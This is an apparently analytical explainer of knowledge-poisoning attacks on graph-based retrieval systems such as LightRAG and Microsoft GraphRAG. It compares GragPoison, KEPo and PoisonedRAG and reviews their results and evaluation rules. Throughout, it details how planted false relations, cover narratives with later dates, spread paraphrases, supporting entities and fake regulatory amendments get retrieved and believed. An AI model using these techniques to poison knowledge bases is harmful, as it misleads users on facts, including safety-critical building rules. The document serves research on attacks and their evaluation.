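$$r^* = \underset{r'=(u,v'),\ v'\neq v}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{x \in X_r} \text{sim}\big(h(r'),\, h(x)\big)$$

Here Xᵣ is the set of questions that depend on the true relation r, h turns a text into its embedding, and sim measures how close two embeddings are. If sim is the usual cosine similarity and all embeddings have length 1, the sum is largest for the relation closest in direction to the average of the questions' embeddings. The four questions about the Arden pump's seal concern a tool, a supplier, an interval and a lubricant, but they all mention the pump and its seal. Averaging roughly preserves what the questions share, which is the subject of the true relation, and dilutes the rest.

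The attacker can get close to the maximum by copying the true relation's wording and changing one entity, because the true relation already resembles the questions that depend on it. None of the four questions names a seal type, so replacing "seal type A" with "seal type B" should barely affect the similarity to them. An attacker who can't see the genuine texts has to reconstruct the wording from the questions, which should still work reasonably well if the questions use the same vocabulary as the manual.

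The sum can be high even when one match is poor. Similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 add up to 2.1, while three similarities of 0.65 add up to 1.95. The first set therefore scores higher on the objective, although the software may never fetch the false relation for the third question.

The objective also suits LightRAG better than Microsoft GraphRAG. In LightRAG, the wording of a false relation can affect retrieval directly, through the relation's keys. In Microsoft GraphRAG, local search starts from entity descriptions, so the copied wording can help only if it becomes part of the description of the pump or the seal. Even then, the false relation's rank depends mostly on its links.

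### When the true relation arrives too

When a false relation closely resembles the true one, the system tends to retrieve both for the same questions. The answering model may then read that the Arden pump uses seal type A and, a few lines later, that it uses seal type B. If nothing explains the difference, the model has little reason to choose the attacker's version. It may choose the claim with more support, mention both or decline to answer.

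*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* measures how often false text fails at this last stage. For each of 150 questions about UK building regulations, split into two batches of 75, the experiment added one false passage that was worded like a provision and gave a wrong value. It then asked every question three times. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required correct values, and was not a refusal. LightRAG's answers cited the planted passage every time, so retrieval had worked, but the attack succeeded in only 16.0% of the answers in one batch and 10.7% in the other. On average, the answers also cited three or four genuine references.

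These passages followed the PoisonedRAG design, so the figures don't measure a competing relation.

*KEPo* explains the weakness of a bare contradiction through conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already read X:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

The exponent adjusts for the number of tokens in Y. If the model gives a ten-token sentence a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the sentence's conditional perplexity is 100, as if the model were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at every step. After several pages about seal type A, a sentence that assigns the same pump seal type B has a higher perplexity than one that repeats the known fact. *KEPo* argues that such a claim integrates poorly with the graph and has little effect on the answer.

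A useful system has to accept some surprising claims, though, such as a real service bulletin announcing a new seal, which would also be surprising after those pages. The attacker therefore has to supply the same kind of explanation for why the false relation differs from the manual.

### The cover narrative

Liang and colleagues surround the competing relation with what can be called a cover narrative, text that explains away its conflict with the true relation. The substitute entity must be plausible, so the text swaps a pump's seal for another seal, not for a drive motor. The text also explicitly denies that the old relation still holds, gives the new one a later date, and offers a reason for the change. For the pump, the false page might claim that the manufacturer replaced seal type A with seal type B this spring because the old seal wore out too quickly.

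These additions make the manual look out of date rather than wrong, so the answering model can accept everything it has read without having to determine which document is false.

To test the elements, Liang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The losses below are averages across datasets.

| Element removed | Average loss of success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plausible substitute entity | 5.2 |
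| Explicit denial of the old relation | 7.0 |
| Later date | 18.3 |
| Reason for the change | 11.6 |

The later date matters most, but its effect varies between datasets. In Liang and colleagues' table of results, removing it led to a 23.5-point drop on the cyber-security questions. Their discussion gives that figure for the medical questions, but the table is the more direct record. If the average weights all three datasets equally, the drop on the geographic and medical questions averaged about 15.7 points.

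Part of that gap may arise because the attack succeeded more often on the cyber-security questions to begin with. The date accounts for about 24% of the successes on cyber-security and about 19% on the other two, measured against the success rates of the GPT-4o attacker who could see the graph.

The four losses add up to 42.1 points, but that sum isn't an estimate of what the whole narrative contributes, because the elements overlap. A sentence about why the manufacturer changed the seal implies that one seal came after the other even without a date, and the date marks the false claim as the newer one even without a reason. Since each may partly substitute for the other, removing both could cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses.

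The attacker in these tests could see the graph, so it knew which relation to deny. An attacker with only the questions about the Arden pump would have to deny an earlier seal without naming it, although for a well-known subject the attacker's language model could often supply the name. The 7.0 points for explicit denial may therefore overstate what denial adds against a private collection.

A sentence stating that the pump no longer uses seal type A could also change how the graph describes the true relation. Because the sentence names both ends of that relation, the extracting model may record it as another copy. The software would then merge that copy with the true edge, and the model might condense the descriptions into one saying that the pump used seal type A until this spring. The true relation would still be in the graph, but its description would now support the false one.

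*KEPo*, which surrounds its false claims with invented histories, also depends on invented steps that lead from the true fact to the false one. On questions about stories, its full single-target attack on LightRAG succeeded 63.3% of the time in local search and 50.7% in global search, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer supported the attacker's chosen answer. Without the invented steps, success fell to 46.5% and 33.2%. These losses of about 17 points are close to the 18.3-point loss Liang and colleagues reported, although *KEPo* removed a whole passage of narrative and Liang and colleagues removed only the ordering in time.

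A cover narrative can claim a difference in scope instead of a change over time. The thesis on building regulations used this kind of narrative in its graph attack, so the false value appeared to apply in circumstances the genuine provision didn't cover. For the pump, the narrative could claim that seal type A is for cold water and seal type B is for hot. Both relations can then appear true, and the answer depends on which one seems to fit the question. The thesis didn't run the same graph attack with a claimed recent change, so its results can't show which kind of narrative works better.

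### Rewording, spreading and repeating the claim

The attacker can also state the same false relation more than once. Liang and colleagues found that several differently worded versions raised the success rate, though the gains levelled off after three versions. Repeating identical text helped little.

The way the software builds the graph suggests why. A second wording gives the extracting model another chance to record the relation if it missed the first, and may add words that other questions use. An exact copy does neither. Even if the model extracts the relation again, the software merges it with the first copy, and condensing two identical descriptions adds nothing. According to Bertelsmann, the edge's extra weight doesn't raise its rank either.

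Spreading the false texts over different chunks also helps the attack. When Liang and colleagues stopped doing this, the success rate fell by an average of 4.2 points. The extracting model processes each chunk separately, so the software can record three wordings in three chunks as three places that appear to support the claim, whereas the model may list the relation only once if all three wordings share a chunk. Any of the three chunks can also reach the answering model as original text.

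The building-regulations experiment shows less clearly where the gains end. Averaged over its two batches, success rose from 13.3% with one false passage per question to 16.2% with three and 24.2% with five, so the larger increase came after the third passage. Each passage contained the target question and competed as text, whereas the extra wordings in Liang and colleagues' test described one relation. The finding that three wordings are enough may not extend to other kinds of poisoning.

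Attackers gain little from exact copies, so searching for duplicates would miss much of the problem. Three paraphrases in three places may not look like copies, and genuine documents also repeat important facts in different words.

### Why a claimed recent change is hard to reject

Companies redesign parts, doctors revise treatments and governments amend regulations. A RAG system that always preferred the older of two claims would miss such changes.

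A model can sometimes recognise a false claim about the past because its training data included the truth. It can't check claims about events after that data ends in this way. If the data stops in autumn, the model learned nothing that could contradict a claim on a page that the Arden pump's seal changed the following spring.

Language models also tend to favour recent text for reasons unrelated to its content. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and Chen, 2025) put artificial publication dates in front of search passages and asked seven models to rank them. All seven promoted the passages with newer dates. Individual passages moved up to 95 places, and the average publication year of the top ten shifted forward by up to 4.78 years. When the models chose between two equally relevant passages, the dates reversed up to 25% of their preferences on average.

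The effect was weaker in larger models, but every model showed it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. They were also asked to judge relevance, and ranking a newer passage higher doesn't mean a model will accept its claims as true. Still, if a system uses a language model to re-rank passages, a preference for recent dates could help a false claim twice, first when the system selects passages and again when the model writes the answer.

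A date can change which fact a model produces even without retrieved text. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined four open-weight models on facts that they had learned in both an older and a newer version. A cue about time in the question moved probability towards the newer fact in every model, by an average of 0.09 to 0.18 nats (natural-log units), or a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. The effect is small and concerns the models' own knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence for the much larger losses that Liang and colleagues measured.

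A false update is especially easy to mistake for a real one in some collections. For example, several official editions of the same UK building provision can coexist, with later booklets amending earlier guidance, so a fabricated amendment looks like another item in the series. In a small test, LightRAG repeated such notices in all 18 answers. The system or its operator has to check where an amendment came from, because its wording doesn't show whether it is genuine. A real amendment would also deny the old rule, give a later date and explain the change.

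## Raising the rank of the false relation

A cover narrative can work only if the false relation reaches the answering model, and a newly invented relation often ranks too low to do so. In its third step, GragPoison surrounds the false relation with supporting relations to raise its rank. *KEPo* instead gives each false fact an invented history and can link several of these histories.

### Why a believable relation can still fail

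So far the attacker has used seal type B, which has genuine links because the manual covers it. An attacker who can't see the manual may pick a seal that no genuine document mentions, such as seal type C. After indexing, seal type C has one link, to the Arden pump. If local search doesn't select seal type C for a question, the false relation has only one end in the selection and falls into the lower group of relations, where seal type C's single link lowers the relation's rank.

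A low rank especially hurts the attack when space is short. Liang and colleagues set the software to retrieve five entities and five relations for each question. Their context was 3,000 tokens, a quarter of the default Bertelsmann reports, with only about 1,200 for entities and relations.

The false relation can also be missing from the community summaries that reach the model. If the clustering puts seal type C in the pump's community, the model may run out of space before it gets to such a poorly connected relation. If seal type C ends up in another community, that community contains few of the entities selected for the question, so its summary ranks low.

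### What the supporting entities do to the relation ranking

For each false relation, GragPoison adds five supporting entities by default and links each of them to both ends of the relation. In the pump example, one might be a puller that supposedly removes seal type C and belongs to the Arden pump's service kit. The puller gives seal type C and the pump one more link each, so five such entities raise seal type C from one link to six.

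Suppose, as before, that local search selects the Arden pump, seal type A and the hook tool. The pump has six genuine links. The attacker's false relation raises this to seven, and the supporting entities raise it to twelve. Each relation's score in the table is the total number of links at its two ends. Suppose also that any relation missing from the table scores too low to matter.

| Relation | Ends selected | Score without support | Score with support |
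|---|---|---|---|
| Arden pump and seal type A | Both | 7 + 4 = 11 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| Seal type A and hook tool | Both | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Arden pump and drive motor | One | 7 + 9 = 16 | 12 + 9 = 21 |
| Arden pump and housing | One | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| Arden pump and control unit | One | 7 + 3 = 10 | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| Arden pump and seal type C (false) | One | 7 + 1 = 8 | 12 + 6 = 18 |

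The two relations with both ends selected always take the first two places. Without support, the motor, the housing and the control unit take the other three, and the false relation does not make the list. With support, the false relation moves into fourth place, ahead of the housing, and the control unit drops out. Bertelsmann's version of the ranking gives the same result if each outside entity has only one link to the selection, because combined degree then breaks the tie.

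The pump's extra links raise every relation attached to the pump, including the true one, so they don't help the false relation overtake it. Only the far ends make a difference. If the true entity v has deg(v) links and the attacker adds k supporting entities to a new false entity v\*, the difference between the two scores is

$$\text{score}(u, v^*) - \text{score}(u, v) = (1 + k) - \deg(v)$$

Five supporting entities are therefore enough for the false relation to outscore a true seal with up to five links, but not one that forty pumps use. The false relation can still do harm without outscoring the true one, because it only needs to appear on the list.

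Supporting texts can also help get seal type C selected. They add mentions of the pump and related tools to its description, which may bring the description closer to the question. If the software selects seal type C, the selection contains both ends of the false relation. The relation then ranks first with support, and would rank second even without it. In this example, getting the false entity selected raises the relation's rank more than adding links to the entity does.

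The supporting entities can be selected too. If the five selected entities are the pump, seal type C and three supporting entities, seven planted relations have both ends in the selection, enough to fill all five places on the list. The true relation is left off, although the model's input may still mention seal type A in the pump's description or in a chunk of the manual.

### What they do to the community ranking

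Seal type C and its five supporting entities have many links to one another, so the clustering may put them in their own community. Liang and colleagues rank communities by how many selected entities they contain. If the software selects the pump, seal type A, seal type C and two supporting entities, the planted community contains three of the five selected entities. A genuine community with the pump and seal type A contains only two, so its summary ranks below the planted one.

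The clustering might also put the pump in the planted community, because half of the pump's twelve links now lead there. Four of the selected entities would then be in the planted community, and only seal type A would be left in the genuine one. If everything stays in one community, the false relation's higher degree still makes it more likely to be included in the shared summary.

Summaries probably mattered less than relations in the experiments. They got only a tenth of the context, about 300 tokens, which may be too little for even one long summary. Liang and colleagues credit both rankings for the gain from supporting relations, but they didn't measure the effect of each separately.

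### How much the support adds

Liang and colleagues found that, when the attacker could see the graph, going from no supporting relations to three raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points. The gains flattened beyond five, with ten adding only about one point. No single element of the cover narrative had nearly as large an effect.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the attack's success without support. Subtracting even 40 points from the success rates of the attacker who could see the graph puts the rate on every dataset below PoisonedRAG's on the same system. A competing relation with a full cover narrative but no support therefore seems to do worse than passages written for single questions.

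Ranking may not explain the whole gain, because a supporting entity can also supply the wrong answer. If the collection contains nothing else about seal type C, a model that accepts the false relation still has no information about which tool removes the seal, and it may fall back on seal type A and the hook tool. The planted puller provides that information. To separate the two effects, Liang and colleagues could have added the same number of links to entities that don't answer any of the target questions, such as the seal's packaging, but they report no such test.

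The point at which gains flatten probably depends on the graph as well. The four graphs in these tests had few relations for their size. The geographic one had 599 relations among 2,744 entities, and the medical one, the densest, had 1,683 among 2,295. Entities averaged between 0.4 and 1.5 links each, so a false entity with six was unusually well connected. Entities in the middle of a two-hop question have at least two links, but many may not have had six.

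The LightRAG graph in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* was denser, with 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations, or about 3.8 links per entity. An adapted version of GragPoison succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, while passages written for single questions succeeded on 33. Those passages were designed to compete as text, yet they also left more wholly planted relations in the graph (7,186, against 6,416 for GragPoison). Adding relations in bulk was evidently not enough. The thesis didn't vary the amount of support, so it can't show whether more would have helped.

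### Steering the system to a chosen answer

To make the system recommend a particular wrong tool, such as a hammer, Liang and colleagues keep the false seal relation and make the hammer one of the supporting entities. The graph then contains a direct path from the pump to seal type C and on to the hammer.

Several questions can still share the false seal relation, but each needs its own chosen answer. A hammer doesn't answer the question about the replacement interval, so the attacker has to add a false interval for that question and a false lubricant for the next. These additions offset some of the text saved by sharing the relation. With GPT-4o as the attacker's model, the text needed per question rose from 122 to 166 tokens on MuSiQue and from 105 to 174 on the geographic questions, more than PoisonedRAG used on either dataset. The increases on the medical and cyber-security questions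 were smaller, at about 15% and 13%, and GragPoison still used slightly less text than PoisonedRAG there.

A seal type that the manual already covers would be a poor choice for this attack. With seal type B, the system may recommend the manual's threaded extractor, which is wrong but isn't the hammer the attacker chose.

### How KEPo builds an invented history

*KEPo* targets a chosen answer for each question from the start, without looking for shared relations. Its attacker can't see the graph or the collection but can query the system and read the answers, an ability Liang and colleagues don't assume.

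The attack on one question has four stages:

1. The attacker asks the system the question and takes the true fact, and a date for it if possible, from the answer.
2. A language model writes a later event in which the chosen answer has become correct.
3. The model writes a path of intermediate developments from the true fact to the false event.
4. The model invents an earlier state of affairs and a path from it to the true fact.

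The finished text is chronological, with background details and supposedly authoritative sources to make it more credible. For the pump, the history might begin with technicians removing seals by hand, move to the genuine hook tool, and end with a hammer replacing the hook tool after reports of damage. Because the text includes the true fact, its entities can attach to parts of the graph already built from the manual.

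The theoretical argument for the path uses conditional perplexity. A ten-token false claim with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ has a perplexity of 100. Suppose that the attacker adds a ten-token path with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, after which the false claim is almost certain to follow. The perplexity of the whole text is then

$$\left(10^{-15}\right)^{-1/20} \approx 5.6$$

Part of this fall comes from averaging the surprise over twenty tokens instead of ten, rather than from a smoother story. Even a path as improbable as the original claim would lower the perplexity to 10. The argument also depends on the path making the attacker's ending nearly certain, but a history of damaged seals could end with many tools other than a hammer.

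An experiment on LightRAG gives more direct evidence. On questions about stories, removing the path from the invented earlier state to the true fact lowered the attack's success rate by 17.9 percentage points in local search and 12.0 in global search. In local search, removing the path to the false event reduced success by about as much, even though the invented earlier state contradicts nothing in the collection. Removing both paths lowered the success rate by 26.7 points in local search and 21.4 in global search.

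Removing a path also shortens the text, which could account for some of the loss. In another test on the same questions, using a simplified version of Microsoft GraphRAG, texts under 60 words did poorly. Success rose quickly with length, more slowly after about 100 words, and hardly at all after 120. Replacing each removed path with neutral text of equal length would have made the path experiment more convincing.

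### How KEPo links several histories

To attack several questions, *KEPo* compares the chosen answers and picks the most similar pairs. It groups the texts that these pairs connect, directly or through other texts. A language model extracts a small graph from each text, and the attacker finds the entity with the most links in each graph. The model then writes false relations between these entities within each group.

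The attacker aims to merge several small poisoned communities into a larger one that ranks higher. If one history leads to a hammer for the Arden pump and another to a mallet for the Corley pump, the attacker could link them through a supposed common service procedure. *KEPo* links only similar answers because connecting unrelated subjects would make the text less natural.

### Results by system

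*KEPo* tested the attack on conventional RAG and three graph-based systems: nano-GraphRAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG 2, whose design was inspired by long-term memory. The paper calls nano-GraphRAG "GraphRAG", but it is a simplified version of Microsoft GraphRAG that answers global questions from only the top-ranked community summaries. The test questions came from older fiction, cancer guidelines and MuSiQue.

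The comparison included PoisonedRAG, GragPoison and CorruptRAG, the attack presented in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the response supported the chosen answer and didn't contradict it elsewhere. The table gives the average success rate over the three datasets.

| System and search mode | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo, separate histories | KEPo, linked histories |
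|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-GraphRAG, global | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| nano-GraphRAG, local | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| LightRAG, global | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% | 52.1% |
| LightRAG, local | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% | 62.8% |
| Conventional RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 80.8% |

KEPo did best on average in every graph-based system, while all the attacks did about equally well on conventional RAG. KEPo still led when the comparison included only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack, although its rates were lower. In nano-GraphRAG's local search, for example, the rate for separate histories fell from 72.2% to 63.1%.

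The comparison puts GragPoison at a disadvantage. *KEPo* re-implemented it from its published description and allowed it one poisoning text per target question, compared with five for PoisonedRAG. In Liang and colleagues' own tests, GragPoison normally used eight texts for each false relation, five of them for support, so the re-implementation may have lacked most of what makes the attack work. Even so, it came close to KEPo on MuSiQue in local search. It scored 80.2% on nano-GraphRAG, against 83.2% for KEPo's separate histories, and 76.3% on LightRAG, against 75.1%.

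Global search was harder to attack in both systems that offer it. *KEPo* explains that a small amount of false text can't easily dominate the summary of a whole community. The weakest result was a 10.3% success rate for separate histories on MuSiQue in nano-GraphRAG's global search. MuSiQue's questions ask for particular facts, which global search isn't meant to find.

The attack didn't depend on a top ranking. On the medical questions in LightRAG's local search, a false text ranked first only 4.9% of the time and in the top five 38.1% of the time, but the attack succeeded on 57.4% of questions. If the top-five and success rates come from the same questions, at least 19% of questions got the attacker's answer with no false text in the top five. Getting a false text into the context may matter more than ranking it first, at least in a system that retrieves many items.

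Changing the answering model made little difference. On the story questions in local search, success ranged from 62.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 64.0% with the small Llama 3.1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently. Using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 instead of GPT-4o to write the histories lowered success from 50.7% to 41.3% in global search, but by less than three points in local search.

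### What linking the histories adds

Linking raised the success rate in all 18 combinations of system, search mode and dataset, but the average gain was only 0.9 to 1.8 points. *KEPo* also varied the number of linked texts on the story questions. The success rate rose until about five texts were linked, then levelled off, and dropped slightly at eight. *KEPo* suggests this is probably because a larger group includes less similar answers, which support one another less.

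Stronger communities can't explain the whole gain, because linking also added a point in conventional RAG, which has no graph or communities. That is about as much as it added in nano-GraphRAG's local search. The additional false text may help the attack simply by being retrieved.

GragPoison's supporting relations have a much larger effect than KEPo's links between histories, probably because they add more of what was missing. Seal type C starts with a single link and no facts about how to remove it. A KEPo history already contains the true fact, several related entities and the chosen answer, so links to other histories improve it less.

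### One relation for many questions, or many facts that support one another

The two attacks suit different sets of questions. If an attacker targets questions about the removal tool, replacement interval and lubricant for the Arden pump's seal, GragPoison can attack all three by falsifying the seal relation once. KEPo needs three histories and might not link them, because a tool, a number of hours and a lubricant are dissimilar answers. If the questions are about six unrelated pumps, GragPoison has no shared relation to use, but KEPo can still link its histories if all the chosen answers are tools.

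KEPo's token use doesn't fall when questions overlap. Generating a history took an average of 695 tokens per medical question, or 732 with linking, compared with 717 for PoisonedRAG. These figures appear to measure the language model's token use, so they aren't comparable with Liang and colleagues' counts, which measure the length of the poisoning text. A history of 100 to 120 words is roughly as long as PoisonedRAG's five short passages.

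In return, each KEPo history can work without the others. If one fails, the attacker loses one answer and a little support for the rest, but a wrong guess about a shared relation can lose the whole group of answers. An operator would also have to find and remove each history separately, whereas removing one false seal relation and the text behind it could restore every answer that depended on it.

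## How often the attack succeeds

GragPoison combines the three steps described so far. When Liang and colleagues tested the whole attack, Microsoft GraphRAG gave wrong answers to between 76% and 96% of the target questions. In an independent test on LightRAG, an adapted version was counted as successful on only 22 of 150 questions. Much, but not all, of the difference comes from what each study counted as a success.

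### GragPoison against PoisonedRAG

Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG and GragPoison on the same four sets of about 300 questions, first on Microsoft GraphRAG and then on LightRAG and nano-GraphRAG. In the Microsoft GraphRAG test, GPT-4o wrote the false text and the attacker could not see the graph. Each pair in the table gives PoisonedRAG's success rate, then GragPoison's. Any wrong answer counts as a success.

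| Dataset | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG | nano-GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% → 89.2% | 59.6% → 89.3% | 60.2% → 92.5% |
| Geographic | 59.3% → 76.1% | 61.9% → 76.8% | 62.5% → 79.9% |
| Medical | 58.9% → 75.8% | 56.8% → 78.6% | 59.1% → 83.3% |
| Cyber-security | 68.4% → 96.4% | 63.2% → 94.7% | 65.7% → 98.4% |

GragPoison did better in all twelve comparisons, by 15 to 33 percentage points. It also led by 16 to 34 points on Microsoft GraphRAG when the small Llama model wrote the text for both attacks.

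With about 300 questions, a rate like 76.1% has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either side. Attacks on questions that share a relation tend to succeed or fail together, and if each group of three or four counts as one observation, the margin grows to about 9 points. Even then, chance is unlikely to explain GragPoison's leads, but it could explain the differences of a few points between the three systems.

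Some of the figures for LightRAG and nano-GraphRAG are also uncertain. Liang and colleagues write that their later experiments, including those on these two systems, used an attacker who could see the graph. But one of the later experiments repeats the guessing attacker's results exactly, so it isn't clear which attacker the figures for LightRAG and nano-GraphRAG describe. PoisonedRAG's LightRAG rates on the medical and cyber-security questions, 56.8% and 63.2%, are also identical to its rates on Microsoft GraphRAG when Llama wrote the text, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

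Liang and colleagues also counted how many of Microsoft GraphRAG's responses contained the false relation itself. The shares were 91.9% for MuSiQue, 81.1% for the geographic questions, 82.3% for the medical ones and 96.4% for cyber-security. The success rates may include mistakes the system would have made without an attack, but these shares limit how many wrong answers can lack the false relation. Such answers make up at most 8.1% of responses for MuSiQue, 18.9% for the geographic questions, 17.7% for the medical ones and 3.6% for cyber-security. Mistakes with no visible connection to the planted relation are therefore a minority of the successes in every dataset.

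The attack worked about as well on longer chains. On 130 three-hop questions from MuSiQue, it succeeded 87.8% of the time.

Success also changed little with the size of the collection. It was 92.5% when Liang and colleagues built the graph from a quarter of the MuSiQue texts and 89.2% with all of them. The text the attacker needed per question fell from 143 to 122 tokens, which they attribute to the larger graph having more shared relations. That explanation is odd, because an attacker who works only from the questions would write the same text whatever the size of the collection. Either the questions changed with the collection or the attacker used the graph. Even the full MuSiQue graph had only 1,876 entities, so the test is weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a company with hundreds of thousands of documents.

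### Getting the answer the attacker chose

When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, GragPoison succeeded on 89.2% of the MuSiQue questions, 74.5% of the geographic ones, 73.8% of the medical ones and 95.0% of the cyber-security ones. These rates are at most 2 percentage points lower than when any wrong answer counted as a success. In the pump example, a system misled about the seal would nearly always recommend the hammer the attacker planted, rather than some other wrong tool.

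This is plausible for GragPoison, because the planted answer is directly linked to the false entity. However, GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue is also the same under both aims, so the earlier doubt about PoisonedRAG's scoring applies here too.

### How much text the attack saves

Liang and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of how much poisoning text GragPoison saves. They write in the abstract that it uses "less than 68%" of the text, apparently compared with PoisonedRAG, but in the introduction that it uses "68% less". On the geographic questions, GragPoison needed 104.7 tokens per question and PoisonedRAG 154.2. That is 67.9% as much, or 32% less, so the abstract is right for this dataset and the introduction is wrong.

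The attack's token saving over PoisonedRAG was largest on the geographic questions, compared with 19% on the medical questions, 18% on MuSiQue and 16% on cyber-security. Liang and colleagues write that PoisonedRAG used 1.3 times more tokens on the geographic questions, but their figures give a ratio of 1.47. Savings were larger with Llama, between 37% and 58%, partly because Llama wrote longer passages for PoisonedRAG.

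The number of tokens per question doesn't account for how often the attack works, so the table shows the tokens used per successful attack in brackets. This is the number of tokens per question divided by the success rate.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison, any wrong answer | GragPoison, chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 148.3 (257) | 122.3 (137) | 166.4 (187) |
| Geographic | 154.2 (260) | 104.7 (138) | 174.3 (234) |
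| Medical | 164.8 (280) | 133.0 (175) | 153.6 (208) |
| Cyber-security | 138.4 (202) | 116.5 (121) | 131.6 (139) |

When the attacker chose the answer, GragPoison needed more text per question than PoisonedRAG on two of the four datasets, but it used less text per success on all four because more of its attempts worked. The attack therefore saves text through its higher success rate as well as through shared relations, and with chosen answers the success rate accounts for most of the saving.

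The number of separate texts may matter more to an attacker than their total length, since every forum post or uploaded page is a chance to get caught. With eight texts per relation, GragPoison needs roughly 700 to 1,050 texts for 300 questions, compared with 1,500 for PoisonedRAG. However, GragPoison's token counts work out to between 34 and 53 tokens per text, above the 30-token limit that Liang and colleagues set. PoisonedRAG's passages roughly kept to that limit.

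### A stricter test on building regulations

Yingyan He's master's thesis of November 2026, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, compares the shared-relation attack with passages written for single questions, using one system and one scoring rule. Yingyan He wrote down the hypotheses and their tests on 4 October 2026, before running any attack, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison after seeing the results. One hypothesis was that the shared-relation attack would succeed more often.

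LightRAG indexed two volumes of UK government guidance on building regulations, split into 850 chunks. Each of the 150 questions depends on a particular paragraph or table, and 120 of them ask for a number, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Yingyan He judged that 93 concern life safety. The attacks tried to replace the correct value with a particular false one. They targeted half of the questions at a time, so the other half could serve as a control, and a DeepSeek model answered every question three times.

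Both attacks used five passages per question, or up to 375 for each half. If every passage became one chunk, planted text made up nearly a third of the poisoned index. That is a large share for a collection of official documents, and Yingyan He did not run either attack on a larger collection.

The thesis's scoring rule is much stricter than Liang and colleagues'. An answer counts only if it contains the attacker's value, contains none of the correct ones and is not a refusal. In the pump example, an answer that recommends the threaded extractor would count, but not one that also mentions the hook tool. The attack succeeds on a question if at least two of the three answers meet the rule. Yingyan He also measured disruption, the share of answers that lack the correct value, whatever they contain instead.

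| Measure | Passages for single questions | Adapted shared-relation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the attack succeeded | 33 of 150 | 22 of 150 |
| Answers that met the strict rule | 24.2% | 17.5% |
| Answers without the correct value | 61.1% | 51.3% |

Yingyan He could not construct a shared-relation attack for seven questions. These questions count as failures in the first row and are left out of that attack's percentages.

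The result went against the hypothesis. Only the single-question passages succeeded on 20 questions, only the shared-relation attack succeeded on nine, and both succeeded on 13. If the two attacks were equally effective, a split at least this favourable to the passages would occur about 3% of the time. Because Yingyan He had registered seven tests, the threshold for the strongest result was 0.7%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that single-question passages are better, but it gives good reason to doubt that planting shared relations is always the stronger attack.

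Repeating the questions greatly changed the success rate under the strict rule. With single-question passages, the attack never succeeded in three attempts on 93 questions, succeeded once on 24, twice on 14 and all three times on 19. The success rate is therefore 38% if one bad answer is enough, 22% if the majority decides, and 13% if all three answers have to be bad. For a technician who asks once, the relevant rate is the average over all answers, 24.2%.

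None of 450 answers from the unpoisoned index met the strict rule, so ordinary mistakes hardly affect the strict success rate. They can explain at most about 13 points of the 61% disruption, because the system answered about 87% of questions fully correctly without an attack. For each of 127 questions, Yingyan He prepared one false value that loosened the regulation and one that tightened it. Both kinds succeeded 18.1% of the time.

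The wording of an answer did little to show whether it was wrong. When the shared-relation attack targeted half of the questions, accuracy across all the answers LightRAG gave fell by 21.6 points, but the share worded as firm requirements fell by only 4.3 points. In another run, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Of the 134 answers that received the top rating on questions targeted with single-question passages, only about 12% were correct.

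### An amendment that the strict rule misses

Yingyan He also planted fake notices of 2026 amendments to three provisions. One shortened a maximum travel distance in a block of flats from 4.5 to 3.5 metres, another widened an escape stair from 800 to 900 millimetres, and the third lowered the guarding at a roof edge from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. Each case ran three times on the main index and three times on a larger one that contained genuine amendments. All 18 answers presented the false value as current.

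None of the 18 answers counted as a successful attack under the strict rule, because they kept the true value and described it as superseded. Ten were scored as correct and eight as partly correct, but a builder who followed any of them would use the false value.

The cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show a serious weakness in the rule. An attack would count as failed if the answer said that the Arden pump used seal type A and the hook tool until spring, and now needs seal type B and the threaded extractor. GragPoison's cover narrative is designed to produce this kind of answer, so a very effective attack can have a low success rate under this rule.

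### Questions outside the attack

An attacker may want the rest of the system to keep working so that users go on trusting it. Liang and colleagues report 100% accuracy on questions the attacker hadn't targeted, for both attacks and in every dataset. They took a random sample of these questions and compared key strings in the answers before and after the attack. The figure therefore measures whether answers stayed the same, so a question that got the same wrong answer both times would count as unaffected.

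The sample size isn't reported. If none of 100 sampled questions changed, the true share of affected questions could still be about 3%. With 30 questions, it could be about 10%.

The claim also can't hold for every question outside the attacker's list. Suppose the attacker targets the questions about the removal tool, the replacement interval and the lubricant for the Arden pump's seal. The question of which company supplies the removal tool isn't on the list, but its answer depends on the same false relation. If the attack works as intended, this answer should often change too. A random sample of questions from a graph with few relations per entity may contain few like this one. The result supports the narrower claim that answers seldom change when they don't depend on the falsified relations.

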